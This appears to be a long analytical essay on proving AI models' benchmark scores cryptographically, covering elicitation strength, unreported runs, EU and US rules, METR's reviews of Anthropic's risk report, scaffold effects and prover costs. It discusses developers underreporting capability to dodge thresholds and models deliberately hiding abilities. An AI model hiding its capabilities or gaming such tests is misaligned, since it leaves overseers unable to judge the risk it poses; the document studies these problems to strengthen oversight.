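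where P(low) = P(low | capable) × P(capable) + P(low | not capable) × P(not capable).

The numbers in this example are invented. Before the test, the regulator thinks there is a 40% chance that the model is capable. If the model isn't capable, it gets a low score 90% of the time. If it is, the chance of a low score depends on the elicitation.

| Elicitation | Chance of a low score if the model is capable | Calculation | Chance that the model is capable, after a low score |
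|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 5% | 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.54) | 4% |
| Ordinary | 30% | 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.54) | 18% |
| Weak prompts picked by the developer | 90% | 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.54) | 40% |

The cryptographic proof is equally valid in all three rows. In the last row, the regulator learns nothing from the low score about whether the model is capable, because a capable model and an incapable one were equally likely to produce it.

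Usually the regulator won't know which row applies, and a modest doubt about the developer's honesty removes most of the benefit of strong elicitation. Suppose the regulator believes the elicitation was strong, but sees a 20% chance that a developer with a capable model would have picked weak prompts. A capable model then gets a low score 22% of the time (0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 90%), and the chance that the model is capable after that score rises from 4% to 14%.

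Whether 14% is too high depends on the stakes. If safeguards cost 1 unit and leaving a capable model without them costs 20 units on average, the regulator should require safeguards whenever the probability that the model is capable is above 5%. It could then waive them only if it was nearly sure that the first row of the table applied.

The conclusion also depends on the starting probability. For a model that is well ahead of its predecessors in general ability, the regulator might start at 80%, and even strong elicitation that found nothing would then leave an 18% chance that the model is capable. A real regulator could estimate the starting probability from similar models, and the chance of missing an ability from blind trials on models with hidden abilities.

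### Weak prompts and unreported runs

A developer gains from a low score because a high one costs money. A company whose model scores above the threshold has to add safeguards, which can delay the release and annoy customers with refusals. A rival that stays under the threshold reaches the market first. According to Bova and colleagues, testing for dangerous capabilities fails mainly because of competition between laboratories and uncertainty about how fast capabilities are growing.

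A developer can pick weak prompts without telling an obvious lie. It can allow one attempt per task, cap answer length, leave out a debugger, or test the public version of the model, which refuses some of the tasks. Each choice has an innocent explanation, such as saving money or matching what ordinary customers see, and an honest developer in a hurry might make the same choices.

But the same company also wants to impress customers with its model's programming ability, so it has probably built a good scaffold for that purpose. A regulator can ask that the dangerous-capability test use elicitation at least as strong as that used for the company's advertised scores. This is easy to check when the prompts are public.

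Unreported runs are harder to deal with. The proof covers one run, and the developer may have made others. Suppose the developer runs several set-ups of ordinary strength and publishes a proof only for the lowest score. A capable model gets a low score 30% of the time with one set-up. If the results are independent, it gets at least one low score 66% of the time with three set-ups (1 − 0.7³) and 97% of the time with ten. A regulator who sees one valid proof and treats it as the result of a single ordinary test concludes that there is an 18% chance that the model is capable. The correct figure is 30% with three set-ups and 39% with ten.

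Making the developer commit to its prompts before the auditor reveals the tasks helps only if the developer can't make ten commitments and later open the most convenient one. The auditor can require a single registered plan, or a public log in which every commitment must eventually have a score beside it. Neither rule would stop the developer from trying ten set-ups on similar tasks in private and then registering the one that did worst. To prove it hadn't done this, the developer would have to account for everything its computers had done, which is a far larger claim than a score. In practice, a regulator has to rely on company records, answers given under a legal duty to be truthful, and employees willing to report what they saw.

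### What the rules ask about elicitation

The most detailed official demands come from Europe. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how. The Code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show they comply with the Act.

Signatories to the safety and security chapter promise elicitation that is at least state of the art. They agree to adjust the computing budget, scaffold, tools and prompts and to fine-tune the model, to reduce the risk that testers miss an ability or that the model deliberately hides one. Their elicitation has to match what the relevant attackers could realistically do. They also agree to keep a safety margin that allows for imperfect elicitation.

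The invented developer's single attempt with its own prompt would fall well short of that, and a proof wouldn't mend it.

European regulators don't have to accept the developer's choice of elicitation either. As Riegler and colleagues explain, the duties for these models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission's AI Office has had the power to enforce them since August 2026. It can request information, ask for access to a model so that it can run its own evaluation, and restrict the model's availability if necessary. The AI Office can therefore move a case in the first table from a row where the developer chose the elicitation to one where the regulator did.

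The European rules have a gap when one company builds a scaffold around another company's model. Under guidance from July 2025, a company that modifies another company's model takes on the duties of its provider only if the modification uses more than about a third of the original training computation. A scaffold uses no training computation, so a firm could use one to raise a model's score from 31 to 60 and have no clear duty to test the result. Riegler and colleagues want that duty to fall on whoever controls the whole system and can foresee what it will do.

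American state law is less specific. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, and to summarise the results of their assessments when they release a new model. Developers choose the thresholds and the elicitation methods themselves. A proved score could appear in such a summary, but nothing in the law makes it sufficient evidence of safety.

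SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer that published a proved score of 31 without disclosing a private run at 55 might have broken the law, even though the published score was true. Cryptography provides no way to deal with unreported runs, but this law gives California one.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it is due to take effect in January 2027. The legislature's original bill would have made developers record their tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and those records would have covered much of the elicitation. The governor negotiated amendments that brought the law closer to California's.

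Congress may still override both states' laws. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports criticism of a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress. The bill would have replaced significant parts of state law with federal rules.

The companies' own policies go further on elicitation than the state laws do. Under its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI aims to approximate everything the relevant adversary could get out of a model, and it tests a helpful-only model with the best settings and scaffolds available. Under Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework, testers add scaffolds and other aids to also assess the systems people are likely to build with the model. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in 2025, testers were likewise to use models without safety training and allow for the scaffolds, fine-tuning and expert prompts that a realistic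 attacker would have. A low proved score from a weak set-up would not meet any of these standards.

Both the policies and the consequences of crossing a threshold can change, though. Mowshowitz reports criticism that version 3 of Anthropic's policy dropped the company's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it can't give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists new thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons. A claim that a model is "below the threshold" therefore means little without the version of the threshold.

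### How an outside judge weighed private evidence

The usual alternative to a proof is to let a trusted outsider look at private evidence and report back, as METR did for Anthropic's August report.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of its models causing a catastrophe by pursuing aims of their own. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or blacked out any part of it but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments.

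The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. After reading examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

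An expert judge with private evidence agreed with the developer largely because the models couldn't do enough damage. That reason assumes an upper bound on capability, which low proved scores can't establish. Anthropic's own report depends on the same assumption. Its first claim in this part is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and its first listed limitation is that they might have stronger ones than the company believes.

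An upper bound from testing had already proved hard to get. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping for a quick upper bound. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and METR reported that it could not bound the model's capabilities with those tasks. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate weeks-long frontier research projects. It based this judgment on the scores, weaknesses it had seen in the model's work, the trend across earlier models and a small amount of extra information from Anthropic. A regulator with only the scores would have had much less evidence for that judgment.

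METR had much more access for a second review in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the public and private versions of the report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". Readers would hardly have guessed how close to two the private version's central estimate was. The company thought this estimate, just under two, was more likely too high than too low, but added that a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private figures and suggested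 that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public statement may have been true, but like a proved score of 31, it left out what someone deciding about the threshold most needed to know. Five days after METR's review, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met its threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

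METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) presents METR's conclusions but omits a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic redacted that evidence because it might help other developers go faster. METR had negotiated the right to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently.

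In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, makes the general argument against relying on such verdicts. She accepts that outsiders have to trust an evaluator not to lie, but thinks they shouldn't also have to trust its judgment on hard scientific questions. If evaluators publish their evidence and methods, other scientists can tell which evaluators are competent, and companies find it harder to get away with hiring friendly ones.

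Cotra also doubts that verification is the most urgent need. Companies' statements about the risk of losing control of AI are mostly too vague to confirm or refute, so in this area she would rather investigators produced new evidence. A proved score is precise enough to verify, but that precision could mislead a regulator who forgets how narrow a question the score answers. Cotra's standard of openness also has limits in practice. When METR investigated an earlier incident, it published an appendix on its methods but withheld its prompts and code.

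If a score is already proved, a regulator's private reviewer doesn't need to spend time checking it. The reviewer can instead examine what no proof covers, such as whether the engineers tried hard, what other runs the company made and whether its staff privately expect a higher score.

### What a certificate should state

Riegler and colleagues propose that developers publish capability as a lower bound and disclose the conditions under which they elicited it, so that others know what nobody has tried. Such a certificate for the invented model might look like this, with costs and dates also invented.

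| Entry | Invented model |
|---|---|
| Model | The weights behind the commitment published on March 1 |
| Lower bound | 31 of 100 cyber tasks solved, so an expected score of at least 23 at 95% confidence |
| Elicitation | The published prompt, scaffold and tools, one attempt per task, no fine-tuning, public version of the model |
| Cost of the elicitation | $300 of computing and two weeks of one engineer's time |
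| Who chose it | The developer, before the auditor revealed the tasks |
| Other runs on these tasks | None, according to a signed statement by the developer |
| Expiry | September 1, or earlier if one of the listed events happens |

The proof establishes that the model scored 31 with the disclosed elicitation. The rest of the certificate depends on statistics, company records and statements from people who can be held responsible for them.

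The certificate lists the money and time spent on elicitation so that readers can compare them with an attacker's budget. In the example, elicited capability allows for $10,000 of computing and a month of an engineer's time. The developer spent 3% of the money and about half of the time, so a reader can see that the search was shallow. The certificate should not include the statement "The model is below the threshold." A developer who wants to claim that has to argue for it separately, with a margin for what better elicitation might add.

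Any decision based on the low score expires, because scaffolds improve and $10,000 buys a longer search as computing gets cheaper. The proof and the lower bound remain valid, since a new scaffold can raise the elicited capability of a fixed model but can't lower it.

Bova and colleagues' model gives a rough idea of how late a regulator could be. With a test sensitivity of 0.05 per point, the next test that can catch an AI model above the threshold lies, on average, 20 points past it. If better elicitation added two points a month, the regulator would learn of the crossing about ten months late. Doubling the sensitivity would halve the delay.

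Under the EU Code, signatories should generally update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months. Six months is also a reasonable default lifetime for a certificate. It should end sooner if a new public scaffold clearly beats the one tested, the weights are stolen or released, or the threshold changes. A fine-tuned version of the model needs its own certificate.

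## What outside researchers can conclude

Researchers outside the AI companies use scores to rank models, track progress over time and check other people's published claims, not to enforce a threshold. In all three uses, a proof rules out some kinds of error and fraud, but the researcher still has to assume something about elicitation.

### Ranking two models

The invented developer's model is model A, and a rival company's is model B. The rival proves a score for B on the same 100 tasks, with the same prompt and scaffold. Then someone publishes a better scaffold, and each company uses it to prove a second score for its own model.

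| | First scaffold | Better scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 31 | 62 |
| Model B | 36 | 45 |

B scores higher with the first scaffold, and A scores higher with the second. All four proofs are valid, so neither company could have substituted a stronger model.

The scores in the first column, 31 for A and 36 for B, don't prove that B is the more capable model. The gap could be luck, since two equally good models would differ by five or more tasks about half the time if their results were independent. Even if the scores were exact, they would show only that A's elicited capability is at least 31 and B's is at least 36, so A's could still be higher. The second column raises these lower bounds to 62 and 45, but B could still be more capable, because a third scaffold might raise B's score to 70. Proving that A is more capable would take an upper bound on B that is below A's lower bound.

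The elicitation gap makes the missing assumption explicit. For a shared scaffold e₀,

C(A) − C(B) = [S(A, e₀) − S(B, e₀)] + [gap(A) − gap(B)]

If no method could beat the better scaffold, the gaps would be 31 points for A and 9 for B. A scored 5 points below B, so its true score would be 17 points above B's (−5 + 31 − 9 = 17). A ranking from one scaffold is correct only if the trailing model's gap doesn't exceed the leader's gap by more than the lead.

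Real models also swap ranks. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra on 63 difficult command-line tasks from the Terminal-Bench 4 benchmark, using four scaffolds that work with either model.

| Scaffold | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 57.1% | 49.2% |
| openJiuwen | 41.3% | 54.0% |
| DeepSeek Harness | 34.9% | 52.4% |
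| PI | 30.2% | 60.3% |

Claude leads by only five tasks with OpenHands, which could be luck, but GPT leads by 19 with PI. Their best results are almost the same, at 36 tasks for Claude and 38 for GPT, so a researcher who compared only those would call it a tie. GPT's lead with PI may be partly due to time limits. PI sets no time limit on commands by default, so a command that hangs can leave the model waiting, but GPT sets its own limits on most commands.

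Changing the prompt can erase one model's lead over another. In *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025) compared models on a test of medical calculations. With the standard prompt, o3 Mini beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 34.0% to 21.0%. When each model was given its best of five prompting methods, Claude scored 35.3% and o3 Mini 34.7%, effectively a tie. Claude's best prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, which o3 Mini does anyway.

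### When a shared scaffold is fair

Testing models in a shared scaffold allows a fair but narrow comparison. A company that has already chosen its scaffold can use the proved scores to choose a model for it, if the test tasks resemble its own.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) measured how much harder it is to rank models than to rank particular pairs of a model and a scaffold. It split the variation in scores on nine agent benchmarks into parts due to models, scaffolds, tasks and their combinations. Reliability is the share of the relevant variation that comes from lasting differences between the things being ranked, so 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means pure noise. It was between 0.935 and 0.994 for model-scaffold pairs, but for models alone it ranged from 0.148 to 0.841 depending on the benchmark.

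Adding tasks barely helps. With unlimited tasks and n scaffolds, the reliability of a model ranking can rise only to

V / (V + W/n)

where V is the variance between models and W is the variance in how well particular models suit particular scaffolds. If V and W are equal, one scaffold gives at most 0.5 and four give at most 0.8. On a web-browsing benchmark, Hardy and colleagues calculated that unlimited tasks would raise reliability from 0.148 to just 0.153. A company that can afford more proofs should therefore consider more scaffolds before it adds tasks.

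The scaffold sometimes matters much less. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 work tasks. For nine of the models, the choice of scaffold changed the average score by 5 to 9.5 points, and stronger models tended to vary less. GPT-5.6 Sol came first in six of the seven scaffolds, though five different models came second in those six. *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026) reports a difference of only 2.5 points between three scaffolds and a far larger effect from the choice of model. Researchers can trust a large lead more than a small one, but GPT's 30-point lead in PI disappeared in OpenHands.

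*Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) warns that giving every model the same plain prompt may favour some models. The repository's maintainers chose plain prompts anyway, for consistency. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, accept either one fixed scaffold or a grid that tests every model in several scaffolds. Testers could also spend the same budget on each model and tailor the scaffold to it, as the definition of elicited capability suggests. The researcher then has to assume that the testers were equally good with each model.

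### Following progress over time

Proofs are especially useful for comparing scores from different years, because scaffolds change but keep their names. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) found three entries on a coding leaderboard that listed the same scaffold and model but solved 198, 277 and 314 of 500 tasks. If each entry had come with a proof, readers could have checked whether the scaffold had changed.

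If the tasks, scaffold and budget stay fixed, rising scores show that newer models do better under those conditions. To treat the rise as growth in elicited capability, a researcher has to assume that the elicitation gap stays about the same across model generations.

That assumption is doubtful. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete reliably, measured by the time a human expert would need. It uses a simple scaffold and a limit of 2.5 million tokens. AISI accepts that this understates what models can do, but without the limit they succeed too often for it to calculate a length. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length under this limit was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. In November 2025, it had estimated eight months.

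With budgets of 50 million tokens, AISI saw substantial gains for both older and newer models, but it has also found that newer models benefit more from extra computation. Elicited capability would then be rising faster than the trend line, and the gap between them would widen over time. McFadyen and colleagues recommend testing each generation of models over the same wide range of budgets.

A fixed scaffold can also exaggerate progress. Suppose the invented developer's previous model scored 12 with the same prompt and scaffold that gave A its 31. An engineer finds in the logs that the older model writes its commands in a format the scaffold rejects, and adds a few lines to accept both formats. The older model now scores 28 and A still scores 31, so the gap shrinks from 19 points to 3, and most of the apparent progress came from the scaffold.

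Li and colleagues saw failures of this kind. The OpenHands scaffold stopped 48 runs of Kimi K3 because the model kept sending an edit command without the required content. In one of those runs, Kimi had finished designing its solution but hadn't written any code. The same design passed in two other scaffolds.

To tell whether a score rose because the model is better or because the prompt suits it better, a researcher needs scores for both the old and new models in both the old and new scaffolds, with equal effort spent on each model. This isn't always possible. When METR (2026) moved its estimates of task length to new tasks and new testing software, it updated only 14 of 33 models. Some of the others were no longer publicly available, and GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed significant changes to the scaffold. Commitments could help with retired models, because a company that kept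 the weights could run an old model in a new scaffold years later and prove that it was the same model.

### Prompts that outsiders can't read

All of this assumes that researchers can see the scaffold. If the developer publishes only a commitment to its prompt and scaffold, they stay secret, as the weights do. The proof then shows that the committed model scored 31 with some prompt and scaffold fixed in advance. Readers can verify the run as easily as before, but they can't judge the effort behind it, because the developer could have spent a month on the prompt or written one that tells the model to give up after one command.

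*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) describes a similar problem on coding leaderboards, which rank entries by model name even though the scaffold is often secret or tuned to raise that entry's score. Changing the scaffold can shift a score by more than the gap between leading models. Zhang and colleagues cite results from the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro in which six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other in a standard scaffold. Moving one of them, Claude Opus 4.5, to a different scaffold raised its score by 9.5 points.

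Secrecy also prevents outsiders from correcting a bad test. Glazunov and Brand could correct Meta's score for GPT-4 Turbo only because they could read and rerun Meta's prompt.

If a prompt contains worked examples from a private test, publishing the prompt could put those tasks into the training data of future models. This justifies hiding the examples, but the developer could still publish the rest of the prompt and the scaffold, and release the examples when it retires the test.

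The danger of spreading attack methods is harder to deal with, because a scaffold that helps one model break into servers may work even better with someone else's. This reason for keeping the scaffold secret is strongest when the score is high. If the score is low because the developer barely tried, the scaffold contains little worth stealing, and secrecy keeps readers from seeing the lack of effort. A developer with a dangerous scaffold could show it to a few trusted researchers, who can check that it matches the commitment.

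Partial disclosure helps outside researchers interpret a score. *CT0* (2026), which presents a cybersecurity model, argues that a Cybench score without a stated budget measures the budget as much as the model. The developer could publish that budget and several other details without revealing its methods.

| Detail | What readers learn from it | What backs it up |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens and attempts allowed per task | Whether the model had room to work | The proof can cover it |
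| Number of configurations tried, and how the developer chose one | Whether 31 was the best, the worst or the only result | The developer's word and records |
| Hours spent, and by whom | Roughly how serious the search was | The developer's word and records |
| The secret scaffold's score with a public model on a public test | How the scaffold compares with ones that everybody can use | A second proof |

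Hours are a weak measure of quality, since one good idea can help more than a month of adjusting prompts. Readers learn more from the comparison with a public model, but a scaffold that works well with that model may work poorly with the secret one. Jo and Wilson propose an "Evaluation Card" on which evaluators also state which factors they held fixed and which they averaged over. Readers could use the card to see how narrow the test was, but they still couldn't try the secret scaffold on another model.

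### Checking a published claim

The proof establishes the published score, but outside researchers still have to assume that the accompanying text claims no more than the test showed.

*What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) suggests asking two questions about a result, both from the journal club of a biochemistry graduate programme: what did the experiment measure, and what claims does that support? If treated cells contain less of a protein, they may be making less of it or breaking it down faster, and measuring the amount doesn't show which. Tests of AI models leave similar gaps. In a multiple-choice test, someone who can't name the capital of Laos may still pick Vientiane from a list with London, Paris and Rome. A model that finds errors planted in published laboratory protocols may not be able to help a user whose experiment has failed. Proving the score would not resolve either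 uncertainty.

The hypothetical developer's score of 31 supports the claim that its model can solve at least some tasks like these. It doesn't support the claim that the model can't help attackers, and certainly not that AI in general can't hack.

Claims about AI in general are common in academic research. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited how papers report the models and settings behind their findings. A database search found 112,303 papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that mentioned language models, and 18,574 of them met its criteria for testing named models. A language model extracted the details from titles and abstracts, and from the full text of 4,766 papers. Two people independently coded a sample to check the extraction.

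Researchers measured how dated the tested models were by comparing the best model in each paper with the best one publicly available at the time of the test. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number and puts GPT-5 at 150.

| Measure | Revised result |
|---|---|
| Median distance behind the best available model | 10.45 index points |
| Growth of that distance | 4.07 points per year |
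| Full texts that give the date of the test | 18.4% |
| Papers on models with a reasoning mode that state whether it was on | 2.2% of abstracts, 21.2% of full texts |
| Full texts on models that can use tools that state whether they had any | 5.6% |
| Full texts that give every applicable setting | 1.2% |
| Abstracts that draw conclusions about AI in general | 52.5% |

The median distance is about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. This figure is uncertain because most papers don't give a test date, so the researchers assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. Assuming no delay raises the median to 14.84, and assuming a one-year delay lowers it to 3.83. In the 746 papers with a usable stated date, the median was 3.52. So the lag is real, but the headline figure may be too high.

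Testing an old model doesn't make a paper's conclusion wrong, and Gringras and Salahshoor didn't repeat any of the experiments with newer models. They found no clear difference in model age between papers with positive and negative findings, though they had expected those with negative findings to use older models.

The core items of a proposed 13-item reporting checklist are the exact model version, the scope of the claim and, where relevant, whether reasoning was on. Reporting these would take about two sentences in most papers. A proved score with public settings would identify the exact weights and show whether reasoning was on, but the author would still have to state the scope of the claim correctly.

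## Letting outsiders choose the questions, with each answer proved

A researcher who thinks the prompt behind the score of 31 is weak can write a better one, but only the developer can run it on the secret model. The researcher could send the new prompt through the developer's ordinary paid service, but a developer that wants to stay under the threshold could recognise the researcher's account and pass the prompt to a weaker model.

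Proved query access is meant to remove that doubt. An outsider chooses the inputs to a committed model and receives each output with a proof that the model produced it. *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic sees this as one use of its prover, since independent evaluators could confirm that they are testing the model customers get.

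### How much the outsider chooses

Proved query access comes in degrees:

- Chosen test: the developer commits to the weights and the auditor then reveals a fixed set of questions, as in zkLLMPoT. The auditor can't react to the answers.
- Adaptive questions: the auditor reads each answer before writing the next question, so it can rephrase whatever the model misunderstood.
- Agent sessions: the auditor runs its own scaffold and tools, and the model works through a task in dozens or hundreds of steps.
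- Fine-tuning: the auditor supplies training examples or a whole training recipe. The developer trains a copy of the model, commits to the new weights and proves answers from those. Ideally it also proves that it followed the recipe.

Chosen tests, adaptive questions and agent sessions all need the same kind of proof, because an agent session is a long series of inputs and outputs. Fine-tuning changes the weights, and proving that a developer did it properly is much harder.

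### One session, message by message

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the invented model could solve one of the 69 cyber tasks it failed. The auditor runs the practice server and the scaffold on its own computer, and the developer runs the model.

| Message or step | What the auditor learns | What the developer learns |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The developer sends its commitment and the rules for running the model | The weights are now fixed, but their values stay secret | Nothing |
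| 2. The auditor sends a prompt describing the server | Nothing yet | The task and the auditor's prompt |
| 3. The developer returns the model's reply, a command that scans the server, with a proof | The model can start the task | The reply |
| 4. The auditor runs the command, then sends the whole conversation, the scan results and an instruction to check the version of every program found | What the scan turned up | The scan results, and how the auditor adapts its prompts |
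| 5. The developer returns a second reply, an attack on an outdated program, with a proof | The model can find this flaw after a general hint | The reply |
| 6. The auditor runs the attack and retrieves the secret string | This elicitation solves the task | Nothing, unless the auditor tells it |

The model keeps no memory between messages, so each input repeats the conversation so far. The auditor writes these inputs and knows they are right, but someone who reads the transcript later would also want proof of the tool responses, the random seeds and the grading of any open-ended answers.

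The auditor doesn't have to wait for a proof before asking the next question. The developer can return answers immediately and prove them later in batches, which is also much faster than proving them one at a time. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) gives FlashProve's speed as 17 tokens per second for a single request and 111 in total for a batch of 24. At the maximum length of 1,024 tokens, proving one request alone would take about a minute, so proving 200 steps in a row would take over three hours. In batches, the average is about nine seconds per request.

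### The provers of 2026

FlashProve handles by far the largest model, with 400 billion parameters. The only earlier proof of that model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, as Constantin reports. FlashProve saves work by proving only the roughly 17 billion parameters the model uses for each token. It also streams the weights through the graphics processor (GPU) a few layers at a time, so it can run on one GPU with about 290 GB of ordinary memory.

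Sable works with smaller models and longer texts. It too goes through the network layer by layer, and it recomputes intermediate numbers where storing them would take too much memory. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) proves each layer separately and uses a chain of hashes to tie each layer's output to the next layer's input, so different machines can prove different layers at the same time. But Wang measured complete layers only up to a width of 128 numbers per token. The smallest GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has a width of 768, so the figures for GPT-2 are projections.

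The table gives one typical result for each system. FlashProve-Next, Song's system for checking ordinary floating-point computations, has the same goal as FlashProve but a different developer.

| System | Model size (parameters) | Text length | Time to prove | Proof size | Weights hidden? | What the proof covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | 400 billion | 1,024 tokens | 9 seconds, in batches of 24 | 19 MB | Yes | One token by default |
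| Sable | 32 billion | 4,096 tokens (at most 16,384 tested) | 92.5 seconds | 141 MB | No | The whole reply |
| NanoZK | 124 million | – | 14 minutes (projected) | 83 KB | Yes | One pass through the network |
| zkLLMPoT | 1.1–1.5 billion | 512 tokens | 41–59 seconds (sum of separate operators) | 18–21 MB | Yes | A score computed on given text |
| FlashProve-Next | 0.6 billion | 152 tokens | 65 minutes | 150 MB | Yes | A random sample of the computation |

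These times can't be compared directly, because the systems ran on different hardware, from a gaming graphics card to a data-centre GPU, and they prove different things. The zkLLMPoT times are sums of separately measured operations, so a complete proof of a real model might take longer.

*DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) proves every token generated by GPT-2 at about 174 tokens per minute, and by Google's Gemma 3 at about 86. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports early figures from the company Attestable, whose prover handles 53 to 77 tokens per second on a model with 31 billion parameters. Its proofs are under 8 MiB, far smaller than Sable's, but the company hasn't named its proof system, so outsiders can't yet judge its security.

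### One token or the whole reply

FlashProve's default setting is a poor fit for an audit because it proves only the model's most likely next token after a window of up to 1,024 tokens. The window may contain both the question and most of the answer, and the proof doesn't show that the model wrote that part of the answer.

Suppose the model replies with a command to scan all of a server's ports, the numbered channels through which programs communicate. The developer replaces it with a command to scan only port 80, where there is nothing to find, then runs the model on the altered text, and the model adds a full stop. The proof that the model produced the full stop is valid, but the command before it is false, so the auditor will probably record a failure.

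A developer could prove a 200-token reply with one-token proofs, but would need 200 of them, each for a slightly longer text. Proving the whole reply at once is far more efficient, because a language model reading a finished text predicts the next token at every position in a single pass, and the prover can compare each prediction with the token that actually follows. This matters when interpreting FlashProve's speed, since in about 221 seconds it processes 24 windows, or roughly 24,600 tokens, but by default checks only 24 of those tokens.

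FlashProve's optional check of the whole reply leaves the developer some freedom to pick a different likely token. Solberg points out that it also accepts truncated replies. This is a serious gap in a capability test, because a developer could stop the reply just before the attack. Sable's proof includes the stopping rule, which requires the reply to end with a stop token or at the agreed maximum length.

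### What a full audit would cost

An auditor tries its own elicitation on all 100 cyber tasks and uses a million tokens per task, or 100 million in total. Solberg puts the cost of a Sable proof at 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens, at public GPU prices. The calculation is

100,000,000 / 4,096 × $0.064 ≈ $1,560

That is less than a sixth of the $10,000 computing budget in the invented example. The proofs would take 26 days to produce on one GPU and fill about 3.4 terabytes, and checking them would take more than five days on a single processor core. A regulator or a large company could easily manage this.

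The figure is only a rough guide because it comes from an openly available model with 32 billion parameters. Leading models may be much larger, and their developers need proofs that hide the weights, which Sable's proofs don't do. FlashProve hides the weights. At 110 tokens per second, it would process the same number of tokens in about ten and a half days, but by default it would check only one token in each window.

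The calculation also splits each task into separate pieces of 4,096 tokens, but an agent needs access to its earlier steps. Longer texts take more time per token to prove because the network compares each token with all the ones before it. Sable takes 253 seconds to prove four texts of 4,096 tokens and 398 seconds to prove one text of 16,384, the same total length. If one part of the time grows in proportion to the length and the other in proportion to its square, a single text of a million tokens would take about eight and a half days. The whole audit would then cost about $51,000 and take over two years on one GPU. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the measured lengths, but it shows how much the cost depends on the length of the agent's memory.

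Proving each step separately would take more computation. A Sable proof covers one prompt and its reply. An agent that takes 200 steps and adds 5,000 tokens at each one produces a million tokens, but the 200 inputs and replies together contain about 100 million, because every input repeats the history. A practical system would have to reuse its earlier work. Song's design links the turns of a conversation through encrypted records and allows tool output between replies, but so far the full version has proved only a reply from a very small model.

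### Proving a random sample

An auditor can save most of this money by asking for only some of the proofs. The developer signs each answer as it sends it, before it knows which ones it will have to prove. The signature prevents it from changing the answer later. After the session, the auditor picks answers at random and demands proofs of them.

If 5% of the answers are false, each check has a 95% chance of missing them, and the chance that 60 checks find at least one is

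1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

Sixty Sable proofs of 4,096 tokens cost less than four dollars.

But a developer can lower the score substantially with far fewer false answers. An agent that takes 200 steps on each of 100 tasks produces 20,000 replies, and one false reply may be enough to make it fail a task. By faking 20 replies, or 0.1% of the total, a developer could turn a score of 51 into the 31 it wants. Sixty random checks would catch this only 6% of the time.

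The auditor should therefore sample whole tasks from those the model failed, because this developer has no reason to fake a success. If 20 of the 69 failed tasks contain a false reply, proving every reply in nine randomly chosen failed tasks has about a 96% chance of exposing at least one fake, and takes 1,800 proofs instead of 20,000.

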